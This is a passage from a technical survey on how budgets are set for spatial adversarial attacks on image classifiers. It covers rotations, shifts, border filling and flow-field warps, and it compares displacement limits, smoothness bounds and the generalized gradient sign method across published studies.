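| 0.8° | 0.3 pixels | 2.9 pixels |
| 5° | 1.9 pixels | 18.4 pixels |
| 7.8° | 3.0 pixels | 28.7 pixels |
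| 30° | 11.3 pixels | 109.1 pixels |

A displacement budget of 0.3 pixels would let a CIFAR-10 picture rotate by about 0.8° and a 299-pixel photograph by about 0.08°. Rotating a CIFAR-10 picture by the 30° limit moves its corners almost four times as far as shifting it horizontally by the 3-pixel limit. When the rotation and the horizontal and vertical shifts are all at their limits, a corner can move 15.5 pixels, nearly half the width of the picture.

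A limit on the angle works like a limit set as a percentage of the width, because a 30° turn moves the corners by about 36% of the width at either size. A fixed limit in pixels becomes stricter as the resolution rises. The longest arrow also describes a rotation less completely than a shift. In a 30° turn of a CIFAR-10 picture, the longest arrow is 11.3 pixels, but the average pixel moves only about 6.

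Barbany Mayor warns that an off-centre rotation contains a hidden shift. Suppose a program places the point (0, 0) at the top-left pixel of a CIFAR-10 picture and rotates the picture around it. By the same formula, a 30° turn then moves the picture's centre 11.3 pixels, while the recorded shift is still zero.

### What fills the empty border

Rotating or shifting a picture leaves parts of the frame empty. A 30° turn empties about 15% of a square frame, and a shift of 3 pixels in both directions empties 18% of a CIFAR-10 picture. In the empty parts, the arrows of the flow field point outside the original picture, where there are no pixel values to copy.

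Engstrom and colleagues filled the space left by the shifted or rotated image with black. The attack therefore adds dark areas that the original may not contain, and it pushes some of the picture out of the frame on the opposite side. A network might fail because of the black areas or the missing content rather than the movement.

To test whether missing content was responsible, they put a black margin around every picture before transforming it, so that nothing left the frame. They trained new networks on these "black canvas" pictures and attacked the networks within the same limits on rotation and translation.

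| Images | Version | Unaltered | Shifts only | Rotations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cropped | 92.62% | 66.17% | 24.71% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10 | Black canvas | 91.81% | 83.38% | 12.44% | 6.55% |
| ImageNet | Cropped | 75.96% | 60.42% | 44.98% | 31.42% |
| ImageNet | Black canvas | 73.60% | 28.03% | 23.81% | 15.38% |

On the black canvas, accuracy rose by less than four points on CIFAR-10 and fell by half on ImageNet. It should have risen sharply if missing content had caused most of the failures. Yang and colleagues cite this experiment to justify reporting only cropped results, saying that both versions give similar figures. That is reasonable for CIFAR-10, one of the two datasets in their main experiments, but not for ImageNet. However, each row of the table uses a different network, so the table cannot isolate the effect of the margin.

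A cleaner comparison keeps the network the same and changes only the fill. In an appendix, Engstrom and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 networks first with black borders and then with borders that mirror the image at its edge. The last three networks were trained with random rotations and shifts.

| Training | Accuracy, black border | Accuracy, mirrored border |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.08% | 5.37% |
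| Random movements, black border | 59.87% | 40.55% |
| Random movements, mirrored border | 41.46% | 53.95% |
| Random movements, both borders in turn | 56.95% | 52.60% |

Changing only the border lowers the second network's score by 19 points and changes whether it scores above or below the third. Two papers that both report "±30° and 3 pixels" but fill the border differently have therefore used different budgets. The first row is less reliable. The appendix gives 8.08%, but the main results give 2.80% for a standard network with a black border and the same accuracy on unaltered images. The appendix does not explain this gap, which is larger than the difference between the two borders in that row.

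### Distance along the set of transformed images

In *Manitest*, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) measure rotations, shifts and changes of scale with a single number. They reject adding up the parameters, since these differ in kind. They also reject the ordinary distance between the original and transformed images, because it stops growing once a moved object no longer overlaps its old position. An object that has moved across the frame and rotated therefore counts as no further away than one that has moved just past that point.

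Their solution is to transform the picture gradually and add up the small changes along the way. Let I_τ be the picture I after a transformation τ, and let e stand for no transformation. A path γ leads from e to τ through intermediate transformations, and its length is

$$L(\gamma) = \int_0^1 \left\| \frac{d}{dt} I_{\gamma(t)} \right\|_2 dt$$

The distance d(e, τ) is the length of the shortest such path, known as the geodesic distance. It is like the distance between two towns along a winding road, measured without leaving the road. Manitest looks for the nearest transformation that changes the answer of the classifier f, and divides by the norm of the picture so that different pictures are comparable:

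$$\Delta(I; f) = \min_{\tau} \frac{d(e,\tau)}{\|I\|_2} \quad \text{such that} \quad f(I_\tau) \ne f(I)$$

A network's score is the average of this value over many images.

The row of four black and four white pixels from the first section shows the difference from ordinary ℓ2 distance. The row's ℓ2 norm is 2 when pixel values range from 0 to 1, and each pixel the row shifts changes one more value from 1 to 0.

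| Shift | ℓ2 distance | Distance along the path | Divided by the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 1.00 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 pixels | 1.41 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 3 pixels | 1.73 | 3 | 1.5 |

The distance along the path grows in proportion to the shift. It could serve as a budget, where the allowed set contains every transformed picture within a chosen distance.

Engstrom and colleagues object that this distance is harder to interpret than a box of angles and shifts. For example, a row of alternating black and white pixels also has a norm of 2, but shifting it by one pixel changes seven values, so the normalised distance is 1.32 instead of the single edge's 0.5. A budget of 0.5 would let the attacker move the single edge by a whole pixel but the stripes by only 0.38 of a pixel. Nor can a reader tell from a score of 1.4 whether the picture turned by 5° or by 20°. The measure covers combinations without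 hand-set limits, but it shares a weakness with the pixel norms because it depends on the picture's content.

To calculate the score, Manitest divides the possible transformations into a grid and checks the grid points in order of increasing distance, stopping at the first one that changes the classifier's answer. In the 2015 experiments, the grid had steps of 0.5 pixels for shifts and 9° for rotations. By the formula above, one 9° step moves the corner of an MNIST digit by 3 pixels, so the search was far coarser for rotations than for shifts.

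A small convolutional network scored 1.7 on MNIST for shifts, 1.9 for rotations with scaling, and 1.5 for all three together. The combined score is the lowest because allowing more kinds of movement can let a smaller transformation cause a wrong answer.

The grid grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, therefore replaced it with a gradient method, ManiFool, which repeats four steps:

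1. Calculate how the pixel values would have to change to bring the network closer to a wrong answer.
2. Find the small rotation, shift or other permitted movement that comes closest to this change.
3. Apply the movement to the picture.
4. Stop if the answer has changed, or return to step 1.

ManiFool then estimates the distance along a direct path to the final transformation, which need not be the shortest path. On 1,000 MNIST digits, with the same distance estimate for both methods, the average distance for rotations and shifts was 1.40 with ManiFool and 1.33 with Manitest. ManiFool took 3.6 seconds per image, while Manitest took 23.9. ManiFool's estimate of the network's robustness was thus about 5% too high for rotations and shifts, and 9% too high for shifts alone.

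Kanbak and colleagues also used the distance as a fixed budget. They applied random transformations to ImageNet photographs at set distances from 0 to 10 and recorded how often each network's prediction changed. A later study, *Data Augmentation with Manifold Exploring Geometric Transformations for Increased Performance and Robustness* (2019), went back to using the average distance to compare networks and training methods.

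### Ranges in studies from 2025 and 2026

*Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) tests much smaller shifts on ImageNet pictures 224 pixels wide. One attacker may shift the picture by up to 6 whole pixels in each direction, or 2.7% of the width. Another may shift it in half-pixel steps, but by no more than 3 pixels. The shifts are cyclic, so whatever leaves the frame on one side re-enters on the other, leaving no border to fill.

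Small shifts can still lower the accuracy of recent networks. A small vision transformer's accuracy fell from 70.4% on unaltered pictures to 50.9% under the worst whole-pixel shift and 52.9% under the worst half-pixel shift. A second version, designed to give the same answer after any whole-pixel cyclic shift, stayed at 68.4% under the worst whole-pixel shift but fell to 62.9% under the worst half-pixel shift. A shift budget therefore has to specify whether it includes fractions of a pixel. Limiting the budget to cyclic shifts also favours the second version, because its guarantee, as Michaeli and Soudry note, does not cover the shifts a moving camera produces, where new scenery enters the frame.

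Airbus researchers Theau and Ducoffe (2026) base their rotation limits on flight conditions. In *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, they study a system that estimates an aircraft's position from a picture of the runway, and count an error of more than 1,000 metres as a failure. They test rotation limits of 2°, 5°, 10°, 15°, 20° and 30°. Angles up to 5° correspond to ordinary crosswinds and light turbulence, 10° to 15° to heavy turbulence, and 20° to 30° to extreme conditions. Airliners rarely bank more than 30° in normal operation. The researchers mirror the picture at the border to avoid black edges. They leave out shifts because these can make the detector switch to a different candidate runway, which breaks an assumption of their search method.

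| Study | Limits | Largest shift per direction, share of width | Border |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | ±30°, ±3 pixels | 9.4% | black |
| Engstrom and colleagues, ImageNet | ±30°, ±24 pixels | 8.0% | black |
| Barbany Mayor, MNIST | as for CIFAR-10, plus shear ±20° and scale 0.6–1.4 | 10.7% | black |
| Michaeli and Soudry, whole pixels | ±6 pixels | 2.7% | cyclic |
| Michaeli and Soudry, half pixels | ±3 pixels | 1.3% | cyclic |
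| Theau and Ducoffe | from ±2° to ±30° | no shift | mirrored |

Recent work on vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, mostly examines whether the models understand rotation. *RotBench* (2025) tests whether they can identify how a picture has been rotated. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), nine open-source models averaged 84.2% accuracy at detecting that an object had turned, but only 37.1% at judging the angle against a 90° threshold, where guessing would give 33.3%. In *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026), models see a string of text and must say what it would read after a 180° turn. Two Qwen models answered correctly 0.29% and 2.05% of the time with the main prompt.

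These angles are not attack budgets. A budget of ±30° would require the model to recognise the object at every angle in that range. A model can do that and still fail to estimate the angle, or estimate the angle correctly and still fail to recognise the object, so the scores cannot be used as a measure of robust accuracy.

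## How is a budget set for a warp that moves every pixel separately?

A free warp of a CIFAR-10 image has 2,048 adjustable numbers, far too many to set a limit for each by hand, as Engstrom and colleagues did for the rotation angle and the two shifts. Zhang and Wang apply the same limit to every arrow in the flow field. This limits how far each pixel moves but not how much its movement differs from its neighbours', so other researchers limit the field's roughness as well, or instead.

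### The longest arrow

Let the arrow at pixel p be ω(p) = (Δu_p, Δv_p). The displacement budget allows every flow field in the set

$$S_\omega = \{\, \omega : \|\omega\|_{2,\infty} \le \varepsilon_\omega \,\}, \qquad \|\omega\|_{2,\infty} = \max_p \sqrt{\Delta u_p^2 + \Delta v_p^2}$$

The 2 in the subscript stands for the ordinary length of each arrow, and the ∞ for taking the largest of these lengths. With ε_ω = 0.3 pixels, the arrow (0.2, 0.2) is short enough at 0.28 pixels, but (0.25, 0.25) is too long at 0.35. A single arrow over the limit rules out the whole field. Each pixel may move up to 0.3 pixels in any direction, regardless of how the others move.

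Zhang and Wang recommend setting ε_ω to 1% of the image size, or 0.32 pixels on CIFAR-10, which they round to 0.3. They found this gave a reasonable trade-off between how the images look and how strong the attack is. In their 2019 tests, it was enough to lower an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 95.6% to 0.1%. All three datasets they tested (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers) have images 32 pixels wide, so applying 1% to larger photographs is an extrapolation.

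### Disc, square or diamond

Ruoss, Baader and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness*, treat the longest arrow as one of a family of measures, the T_p norms:

$$\|\omega\|_{T_p} = \max_p \|\omega(p)\|_p$$

The p under "max" and in ω(p) is a pixel, while the subscript in T_p shows how an arrow is measured. T_2 uses ordinary length, so it is the same as Zhang and Wang's norm and the size that Alaifari and colleagues report for ADef. T_1 adds the horizontal and vertical parts of the arrow, and T_∞ takes the larger of the two. The choice of norm changes the shape of the region from which a pixel may take its new value. The table shows these regions for a limit of 0.3 pixels.

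| Norm | Condition on each arrow | Shape of the region | Area (square pixels) | Longest possible arrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T_1 | \|Δu\| + \|Δv\| ≤ 0.3 | diamond | 0.18 | 0.30 pixels |
| T_2 | √(Δu² + Δv²) ≤ 0.3 | disc | 0.28 | 0.30 pixels |
| T_∞ | \|Δu\| ≤ 0.3 and \|Δv\| ≤ 0.3 | square | 0.36 | 0.42 pixels |

The diamond fits inside the disc, which fits inside the square, so a network's true robust accuracy at 0.3 pixels cannot be higher under T_∞ than under T_2, or higher under T_2 than under T_1. The gaps can be large. On one MNIST network with a limit of 0.5 pixels, Ruoss and colleagues certified 79% of the images under T_1, 74% under T_2 and 50% under T_∞.

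### What the longest arrow misses

For example, the brightness in part of a row could rise by 20 levels from each pixel to the next, and keep rising at the same rate on either side. In one warp, every pixel takes its value from 0.3 pixels to its right. In another, the direction alternates between right and left from one pixel to the next, and the distance is still 0.3 pixels.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
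|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 | 140 |
| All arrows +0.3 | 46 | 66 | 86 | 106 | 126 | 146 |
| Arrows alternating between +0.3 and −0.3 | 46 | 54 | 86 | 94 | 126 | 134 |

The uniform shift makes the gradient slightly brighter but keeps it even. The alternating warp turns it into stripes, with steps of 8, 32, 8, 32 and 8 levels between neighbouring pixels. Yet in both warps the longest arrow is 0.3 pixels and every pixel changes by exactly 6 levels, so neither the longest arrow nor the ℓ∞ pixel distance distinguishes them.

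Ruoss and colleagues make the same point with a handwritten digit, noting that moving every pixel independently by up to one pixel can produce a blocky picture that people easily recognise as unnatural. Zhang and Wang observed that warped pictures resemble the originals less as ε_ω approaches 1 pixel, though the overall structure survives. They attributed the loss of resemblance to the lack of a smoothness penalty.

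### Limiting the difference between neighbours

To rule out such warps, Ruoss and colleagues add a smoothness bound, γ. For every two pixels p and q that are next to each other in a row or column, they require

$$|\Delta u_p - \Delta u_q| \le \gamma \qquad\text{and}\qquad |\Delta v_p - \Delta v_q| \le \gamma$$

γ limits the ℓ∞ norm of the difference between two neighbouring arrows. The idea comes from stAdv's flow loss, but the flow loss adds up the differences over the whole picture, while γ limits each one. In the alternating example, neighbouring arrows differ by 0.6 pixels, so any γ below 0.6 rules it out. A γ of 0.6 or more has no effect at a displacement limit of 0.3, because two arrows within that limit cannot differ by more than 0.6 in either component.

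A translation has a γ of zero because all its arrows are equal. The smoothness bound alone would therefore allow translations of any length, so it cannot replace the displacement budget.

For a rotation, take the backward arrows from the first section, ω(p) = R₋θ p − p, where R₋θ is the matrix that undoes a turn by θ. The neighbour to the right of p is at p + e, with e = (1, 0). Subtracting one arrow from the other gives

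$$\omega(p+e) - \omega(p) = R_{-\theta}\,e - e = (\cos\theta - 1,\; -\sin\theta)$$

The difference does not depend on the position p, so it is the same everywhere in the picture. For vertical neighbours, the two parts swap and the sine changes sign. For angles up to 90°, sin θ is at least as large as 1 − cos θ, so a rotation by θ needs a γ of sin θ.

| Rotation | γ needed | Longest arrow, 32-pixel image | Longest arrow, 299-pixel image |
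|---|---|---|---|
| 0.57° | 0.01 | 0.2 pixels | 2.1 pixels |
| 5.7° | 0.1 | 2.2 pixels | 21.1 pixels |
| 30° | 0.5 | 11.3 pixels | 109.1 pixels |

In a smooth warp, the longest arrow grows with the image, but γ does not, because the differences between neighbouring arrows are about the same at every resolution. The largest finite γ that Ruoss and colleagues tested was 0.1, a fifth of what a 30° rotation needs. They recommend specialised methods to handle attackers who can only rotate the image.

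Limiting γ also keeps the picture's content in order. Pixel 10 in a row takes its value from position 10 + Δu₁₀, and pixel 11 from 11 + Δu₁₁. The distance between these two places is

$$1 + \Delta u_{11} - \Delta u_{10} \ge 1 - \gamma$$

As long as γ is below 1, pixel 11 takes its value from a point to the right of pixel 10's. If their displacements were +0.7 and −0.7, pixel 10 would take its value from 10.7 and pixel 11 from 10.3, which would reverse that part of the image.

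A displacement budget below half a pixel prevents such reversals without any γ, because two displacements within it cannot differ by a whole pixel. Whether Zhang and Wang's 1% rule gives a budget that small depends on the size of the image.

| Image width | 1% of the width | Largest possible difference between neighbours | Can neighbours swap places? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 pixels | 0.28 pixels | 0.56 pixels | no |
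| 32 pixels | 0.32 pixels | 0.64 pixels | no |
| 224 pixels | 2.24 pixels | 4.48 pixels | yes |
| 299 pixels | 2.99 pixels | 5.98 pixels | yes |

The 1% rule allows an attacker to scramble fine detail in images at least 50 pixels wide, but not in the smaller images of CIFAR-10. Alaifari and colleagues used a limit of 3 pixels on 299-pixel photographs, almost exactly 1%, and described the resulting deformations as small provided the flow fields are smooth. The 1% rule does not guarantee smoothness unless a smoothness bound is added.

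### Two limits at once

When a budget has two numbers, results can't all be put in a single order. A budget of 0.3 pixels and γ = 0.1 allows arrows that alternate between +0.05 and −0.05 pixels, which a budget of 0.5 pixels and γ = 0.01 forbids. The second budget allows smooth warps with arrows of up to 0.5 pixels, which the first forbids. Neither set of allowed warps contains the other, so researchers can't tell from a higher accuracy under one budget which is the easier test. To compare fairly, they have to hold one number fixed while they vary the other. Ruoss and colleagues do this by testing limits of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 pixels, each with γ at 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 and with no bound on γ.

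With the smallest of these γ values, 0.001, no pixel in a CIFAR-10 image can move more than 0.031 pixels horizontally or vertically. Like Alaifari and colleagues, Ruoss and colleagues consider only flow fields whose arrows stay inside the picture, so no arrow in the leftmost column may point left and none in the rightmost column may point right. The horizontal part of the arrows can change by at most 31 × 0.001 = 0.031 pixels across a row, so given these restrictions at the edges, no pixel in the row can move further than that to either side. The same reasoning applies vertically.

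Taken literally, the limits of 0.3 and 0.5 pixels therefore allow exactly the same warps when γ is 0.001. Yet on one CIFAR-10 network, Ruoss and colleagues could certify 73% of images at 0.3 pixels but only 48% at 0.5. The drop must come from how they calculate the certificate, since the set of warps did not grow. The border rule also excludes every translation, although they use translation as their example of a perfectly smooth field.

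### Measures from the study of smooth deformations

Keeping rows and columns in order does not quite prevent folding, because a small patch can still turn over diagonally. Mathematicians test for this with the Jacobian determinant, which gives the area of the original picture that the warp fits into one pixel of the new one:

$$J = \Big(1 + \frac{\partial \Delta u}{\partial u}\Big)\Big(1 + \frac{\partial \Delta v}{\partial v}\Big) - \frac{\partial \Delta u}{\partial v}\,\frac{\partial \Delta v}{\partial u}$$

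On a pixel grid, the derivatives are the differences between neighbouring arrows. A value of 1 means that the area stays the same. Because the arrows run backwards, a value above 1 means that the content shrinks, and a negative value means that the patch has turned over. If no difference exceeds γ, then for γ up to 1

$$J \ge (1-\gamma)^2 - \gamma^2 = 1 - 2\gamma$$

So any γ below 0.5 rules out folding. With γ = 0.6, the arrows could change by (−0.6, 0.6) for each step to the right and by (0.6, −0.6) for each step down. This gives J = 0.4² − 0.6² = −0.2, so the patch turns over even though every row and column stays in order.

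Medical researchers use the determinant to describe how tissue changes shape. For example, *Deformation Driven Seq2Seq Longitudinal Tumor and Organs-at-Risk Prediction for Radiotherapy* (2021) uses maps of the determinant to check predictions of how tumours and nearby organs grow or shrink.

Bending energy is the average squared second derivative of the arrows, which measures how quickly the warp's slope changes from place to place. *AutoFFS* (2026) uses it in a targeted attack for planning facial feminization surgery. The method deforms a three-dimensional scan until a group of classifiers predicts the target class, and it adds a bending energy penalty to the loss to keep the deformation smooth. Like stAdv's flow loss, this penalty discourages rough warps but sets no limit on how rough they can be.

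The measures rank the same warps of a CIFAR-10 image very differently.

| Warp | Longest arrow | γ needed | Determinant | Bending energy per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift by 3 pixels | 3.0 pixels | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rotation by 30° | 11.3 pixels | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Horizontal squeeze (arrow 0.1x at column x) | 3.1 pixels | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Columns alternating between +0.3 and −0.3 | 0.3 pixels | 0.6 | 0.4 or 1.6 | 1.44 |

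The alternating warp has the shortest arrows but needs the largest γ. Bending energy is zero for the other three because their arrows change at a constant rate across the picture or not at all. Shifts and rotations of any size leave the determinant unchanged, since neither changes an area. Only the longest arrow is above zero whenever any pixel moves, so the other measures can supplement a displacement budget but cannot replace it.

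Another approach restricts the attacker to smooth warps. *SRAW-Attack* (2026), an attack on systems that recognise targets in radar images, moves a small number of control points and uses a thin-plate spline to calculate how every other pixel moves. A thin-plate spline is the formula for the least bent surface that passes through a given set of points. This makes the warp smooth, but its size still depends on how far the control points move. A budget here would have to state the number of control points, their positions and how far each may move.

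### Limits on a total or an average

*DeformRS* (2021), a paper on certificates, limits the ℓ2 norm of the flow field, which is the square root of the sum of the squared arrow lengths. This limit follows the ℓ2 budget used for pixel attacks, and it also constrains shifts of the whole image. But if all N pixels move by the same distance d, the norm is d√N, so a fixed budget permits smaller shifts in images with more pixels.

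In its CIFAR-10 experiments, *DeformRS* reports a certified accuracy of 60% at a radius of 2 pixels. This radius limits the norm of the displacements of all pixels taken together. It allows a single pixel to move by 2 pixels if all the others stay still, but it allows a uniform shift of only 0.06 pixels. Shifting a whole 1,024-pixel image by 2 pixels gives a norm of 2 × 32 = 64. (The paper gives √(2N), where N is the number of pixels, or about 45, which is too low.) *DeformRS* makes clear that its certificates for free warps cover only imperceptible deformations.

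Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2020), in *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations*, limit a modified flow loss instead. Theirs is a universal attack, meaning that it looks for one flow field that fools the network on as many images as possible. They preferred a fixed limit to stAdv's penalty, whose weight may differ between datasets. With r for one of the four directions (up, down, left and right) and p + r for the neighbour of p in that direction, their limit is

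$$\max_{r}\ \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p} \|\omega(p) - \omega(p+r)\|_2^2}\ \le\ 0.1$$

This is the root-mean-square difference between neighbouring arrows, taken in the direction where it is largest. It avoids one fault of the original flow loss because, as an average, it does not grow with the number of pixels.

The limit does not have to hold for each pair of neighbours separately, although Zhang and colleagues say that it does. Suppose one arrow in the middle of a CIFAR-10 image has length a and all the others are zero. In each direction, two of the 1,024 differences have length a, so the limit is met if 2a²/1,024 ≤ 0.01. The arrow can therefore be almost 2.3 pixels long, more than twenty times the 0.1 that they give for each pair. In an image 224 pixels wide, it can be 15.8 pixels long.

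A uniform shift still scores zero, so the limit allows shifts of any length. The attack can produce large shifts because it rescales its flow field to meet the limit. A neural network proposes a field with values between 0 and 1, and the attack multiplies it by whatever factor brings the score to exactly 0.1. If the proposed values are all close to 0.5 and the score is 0.01, the factor is 10, and the whole picture shifts by about 5 pixels along each axis.

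Zhang and colleagues chose the limit of 0.1 by looking at examples. Some pictures seemed unchanged even at higher values, while in others the distortion became visible above 0.1, especially where straight lines had become curved. Adding the warp to a pixel attack with a budget of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 raised the success rate against one CIFAR-10 network from 84.25% to 89.59%. We can't say how much movement produced this gain, because the limit of 0.1 does not determine how far the pixels moved.

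### Budgets that depend on the number of steps

Sun, Li and Lin (2021), in *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, replaced stAdv's smoothness term with a norm limit on the flow field. After each step, their attack limits each pixel's horizontal and vertical displacements to at most ε_F in either direction, so the allowed region for each pixel is a square, as with T_∞. They set ε_F to 0.3 on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256 but don't state the unit. If it is in pixels, their square contains Zhang and Wang's disc and has 27% more area. If it is in the coordinates that image-warping programs often use, which run from −1 to 1 across the picture, 0.3 is 15% of the width, or 4.8 pixels on CIFAR-10.

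Sun and colleagues fix ε_F and vary the attack's strength by changing the number of steps. If the attack starts from the unaltered picture and each step changes each component of a pixel's displacement by at most α, then neither component can exceed kα after k steps. While kα is below ε_F = 0.3, the number of steps limits the displacement more tightly than ε_F does.

Besides the flow field, the attack uses a matrix of six numbers that can rotate, shift and scale the picture. On CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256, each number may differ by up to 1.0 from its value for an unaltered picture. This limit is too loose to be useful without the step count, because it allows a scale of zero, at which every pixel takes its colour from the same point and the whole picture becomes a single colour. A very large pixel budget allows the same result.

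Two other attacks change the limit during the search. *SSTA* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) warps only the most conspicuous part of a picture, which a separate program picks out. It limits the flow field by a budget ξ of, for example, 0.01, and updates ξ during the search. The paper does not specify the norm, the unit or the rule for the updates. If the attack has not succeeded after a set number of steps, it also enlarges the region it may warp. In tests on five ImageNet networks, its success rate was 99.86% on one and 100% on the others. These rates are weak evidence of which network is more robust, because *SSTA* relaxes its limits on the images where it fails.

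Liu, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *STBA*, do give a rule. Their attack sees only the network's outputs and may query it a limited number of times. The budget starts at a small value such as 0.1 and rises to ξ_max in T equal steps:

$$\xi_t = \xi_{t-1} + \frac{\xi_{max} - \xi_0}{T}$$

At each step, the attack clips each component of every arrow to at most ξ_t in size. Suppose ξ_max is 0.5 and T is 40, so the budget rises by 0.01 per step. A network that fails at step 5 has withstood everything the attack tried up to a budget of 0.14, while one that fails at step 35 has withstood it up to 0.44. Both count equally toward the success rate, but recording ξ_t when the attack succeeds would give a rough curve of accuracy against budget. The success rate at the end of the search has a clear meaning only if ξ_max is stated.

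Even then, STBA's figures would not be comparable with those of an attack that warps the whole picture. STBA separates the fine detail from a blurred version of the picture, moves only the detail and adds the blurred version back, so the same arrows produce different images in the two attacks.

The table compares the limits. Its last column gives the longest uniform shift that each would permit on a CIFAR-10 image.

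| Source | What it limits | Setting | Is the set fixed in advance? | Longest uniform shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Wang | longest arrow | 0.3 pixels | yes | 0.3 pixels |
| Ruoss and colleagues | T_∞ norm and difference between neighbours | 0.3 pixels, γ = 0.1 | yes | none (border rule) |
| *DeformRS* | ℓ2 norm of the whole field | 2 pixels | yes | 0.06 pixels |
| Zhang and colleagues | root-mean-square difference between neighbours | 0.1 | yes | no limit |
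| Sun and colleagues | horizontal and vertical parts of each arrow | 0.3, no unit | yes, if the unit is known | 0.42 or 6.8 pixels |
| Liu and colleagues, SSTA | flow field and region | ξ of about 0.01, updated | no | varies |
| Liu and colleagues, STBA | horizontal and vertical parts of each arrow | ξ from 0.1 to ξ_max | only at ξ_max | varies |

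## How closely does a displacement budget match the pixel ε-ball?

Zhang and Wang modelled their displacement budget on the pixel ε-ball. Like the ε-ball, their set of allowed flow fields has a centre, a radius and a simple rule for moving back inside. The match fails when a flow field is applied to an image, because the same displacement can change one pixel by a third of the colour range and leave another unchanged.

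### The same search with arrows instead of colour values

The table compares the two attacks, using the settings with which Zhang and Wang tested CIFAR-10 networks in 2019. Each attack took 20 steps.

| | Pixel attack | Spatial attack |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | the unaltered image | the flow field whose arrows all have length zero |
| Radius | 8 colour levels | 0.3 pixels |
| Numbers to choose | 3,072 | 2,048 |
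| Random start | a random change of up to 8 levels in each value | a random arrow of up to 0.3 pixels at each pixel |
| Step | 2 levels up or down for each value | 0.15 pixels for each arrow, in the direction of its gradient |
| Move back inside | cut each change to 8 levels and each value to the valid range | shorten each arrow to 0.3 pixels |

As with ε_x, a larger ε_ω cannot raise a network's true robust accuracy. The spatial attack needs no check for valid colour values, because interpolation only averages values already in the picture.

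The step needed the most adaptation. PGD applies the sign function to each colour value's gradient, which keeps the direction (up or down) and discards the size. This is the same as dividing a number by its absolute value. An arrow can point in any direction in the plane, so Zhang and Wang divide its gradient by its length:

$$\overrightarrow{\mathrm{sign}}([u, v]) = \frac{[u, v]}{\sqrt{u^2 + v^2}}$$

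They call the resulting attack the generalized gradient sign method. It starts from a random flow field within the budget and repeats four steps:

1. Warp the original image with the current flow field.
2. For each arrow, calculate the gradient, which gives the direction in which moving the arrow's end would raise the loss fastest.
3. Scale every gradient to length 1, multiply it by the step size α and add it to the arrow.
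4. Shorten any arrow longer than ε_ω to exactly ε_ω, keeping its direction.

With T(x, ω) for the image x warped by ω, and Π for the shortening in step 4, one round is

$$\omega^{t+1} = \Pi_{S_\omega}\big(\omega^t + \alpha \cdot \overrightarrow{\mathrm{sign}}(\nabla_\omega L(T(x, \omega^t), y; \theta))\big)$$

For example, suppose an arrow (0.2, 0.1) has the gradient (0.003, 0.004). The gradient has length 0.005, so scaling it to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8), and a step of 0.15 pixels adds (0.09, 0.12) to the arrow. The new arrow, (0.29, 0.22), is about 0.36 pixels long. Shortening it to 0.3 pixels gives about (0.24, 0.18).

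If the gradient stayed constant, this step would raise the loss more than any other step that moves no arrow by more than α, just as the ordinary sign step would under a limit on the change to each colour value.

Sun and colleagues apply the sign function separately to the horizontal and vertical parts of each arrow's gradient. The gradients (0.001, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1) therefore produce the same diagonal step, although the first is almost vertical. Diagonal steps suit their square limit, whose corners lie on the diagonals, but not a disc.

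### Why the attack adds up the arrows and warps only once

Every round of Zhang and Wang's method warps the original image. Warping the previous round's image a little further would be simpler, but they warn that accumulated errors would make it distorted and blurry.

Interpolation causes the blur. The table shows the black-and-white edge from the first section after it moves 0.3 pixels right and then 0.3 pixels back.

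| Pixel | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 255 | 255 |
| Moved 0.3 pixels to the right | 0 | 0 | 178.5 | 255 |
| Moved back by warping the warped picture | 0 | 53.6 | 201.5 | 255 |
| Moved back by adding the arrows and warping the original | 0 | 0 | 255 | 255 |

The movements add up to zero in both of the last two rows, but warping twice changed two pixels by more than 50 levels because the second interpolation averaged values that the first had already averaged. An attack that warped the picture repeatedly could therefore change it considerably while its recorded displacement stayed at zero, and the budget would not limit that change.

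ADef warps the already warped picture again in each round. Alaifari and colleagues add up the flow fields from all the rounds and use the length of the longest vector in the sum as the size of the deformation. They describe the sum as a good approximation when the number of rounds is moderate, as it was in their tests. They also offer a version that warps the original once with the summed field. When Sun and colleagues combine a free warp with a rotation or shift, they avoid repeated warping by adding the two movements first and reading each new pixel from the original picture.

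### How much a pixel changes when it moves

To convert a displacement into a change in colour, treat the picture as a smooth surface whose height is the pixel value. Let ∇x(p) be its slope at pixel p, in levels per pixel of distance. For a short arrow,

$$\tilde{x}(p) - x(p) \approx \omega(p) \cdot \nabla x(p)$$

The change is the arrow's length times the slope in its direction. ADef uses the same relation to calculate its gradients. The table applies it to arrows that point directly up or down the slope.

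| Part of the picture | Slope | Change from 0.3 pixels | Movement that changes the value by 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp edge between black and white | 255 levels per pixel | about 76 levels | 0.03 pixels |
| Gentle ramp | 10 levels per pixel | 3 levels | 0.8 pixels |
| Flat area | 0 | 0 | none is large enough |

The same displacement budget ε_ω allows very different pixel changes on different images, and in different parts of the same image. Halving a photograph's contrast halves every pixel change that a given warp makes, while a pixel budget of 8 levels still lets every pixel change by up to 8 levels. Some of this mismatch is intentional, as researchers turned to displacement because pixel distances depend so strongly on contrast.

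In a flat area, the gradient of the loss with respect to the displacement is also zero, so the generalized sign would divide zero by zero. A program has to treat this case separately, for example by leaving the displacement unchanged.

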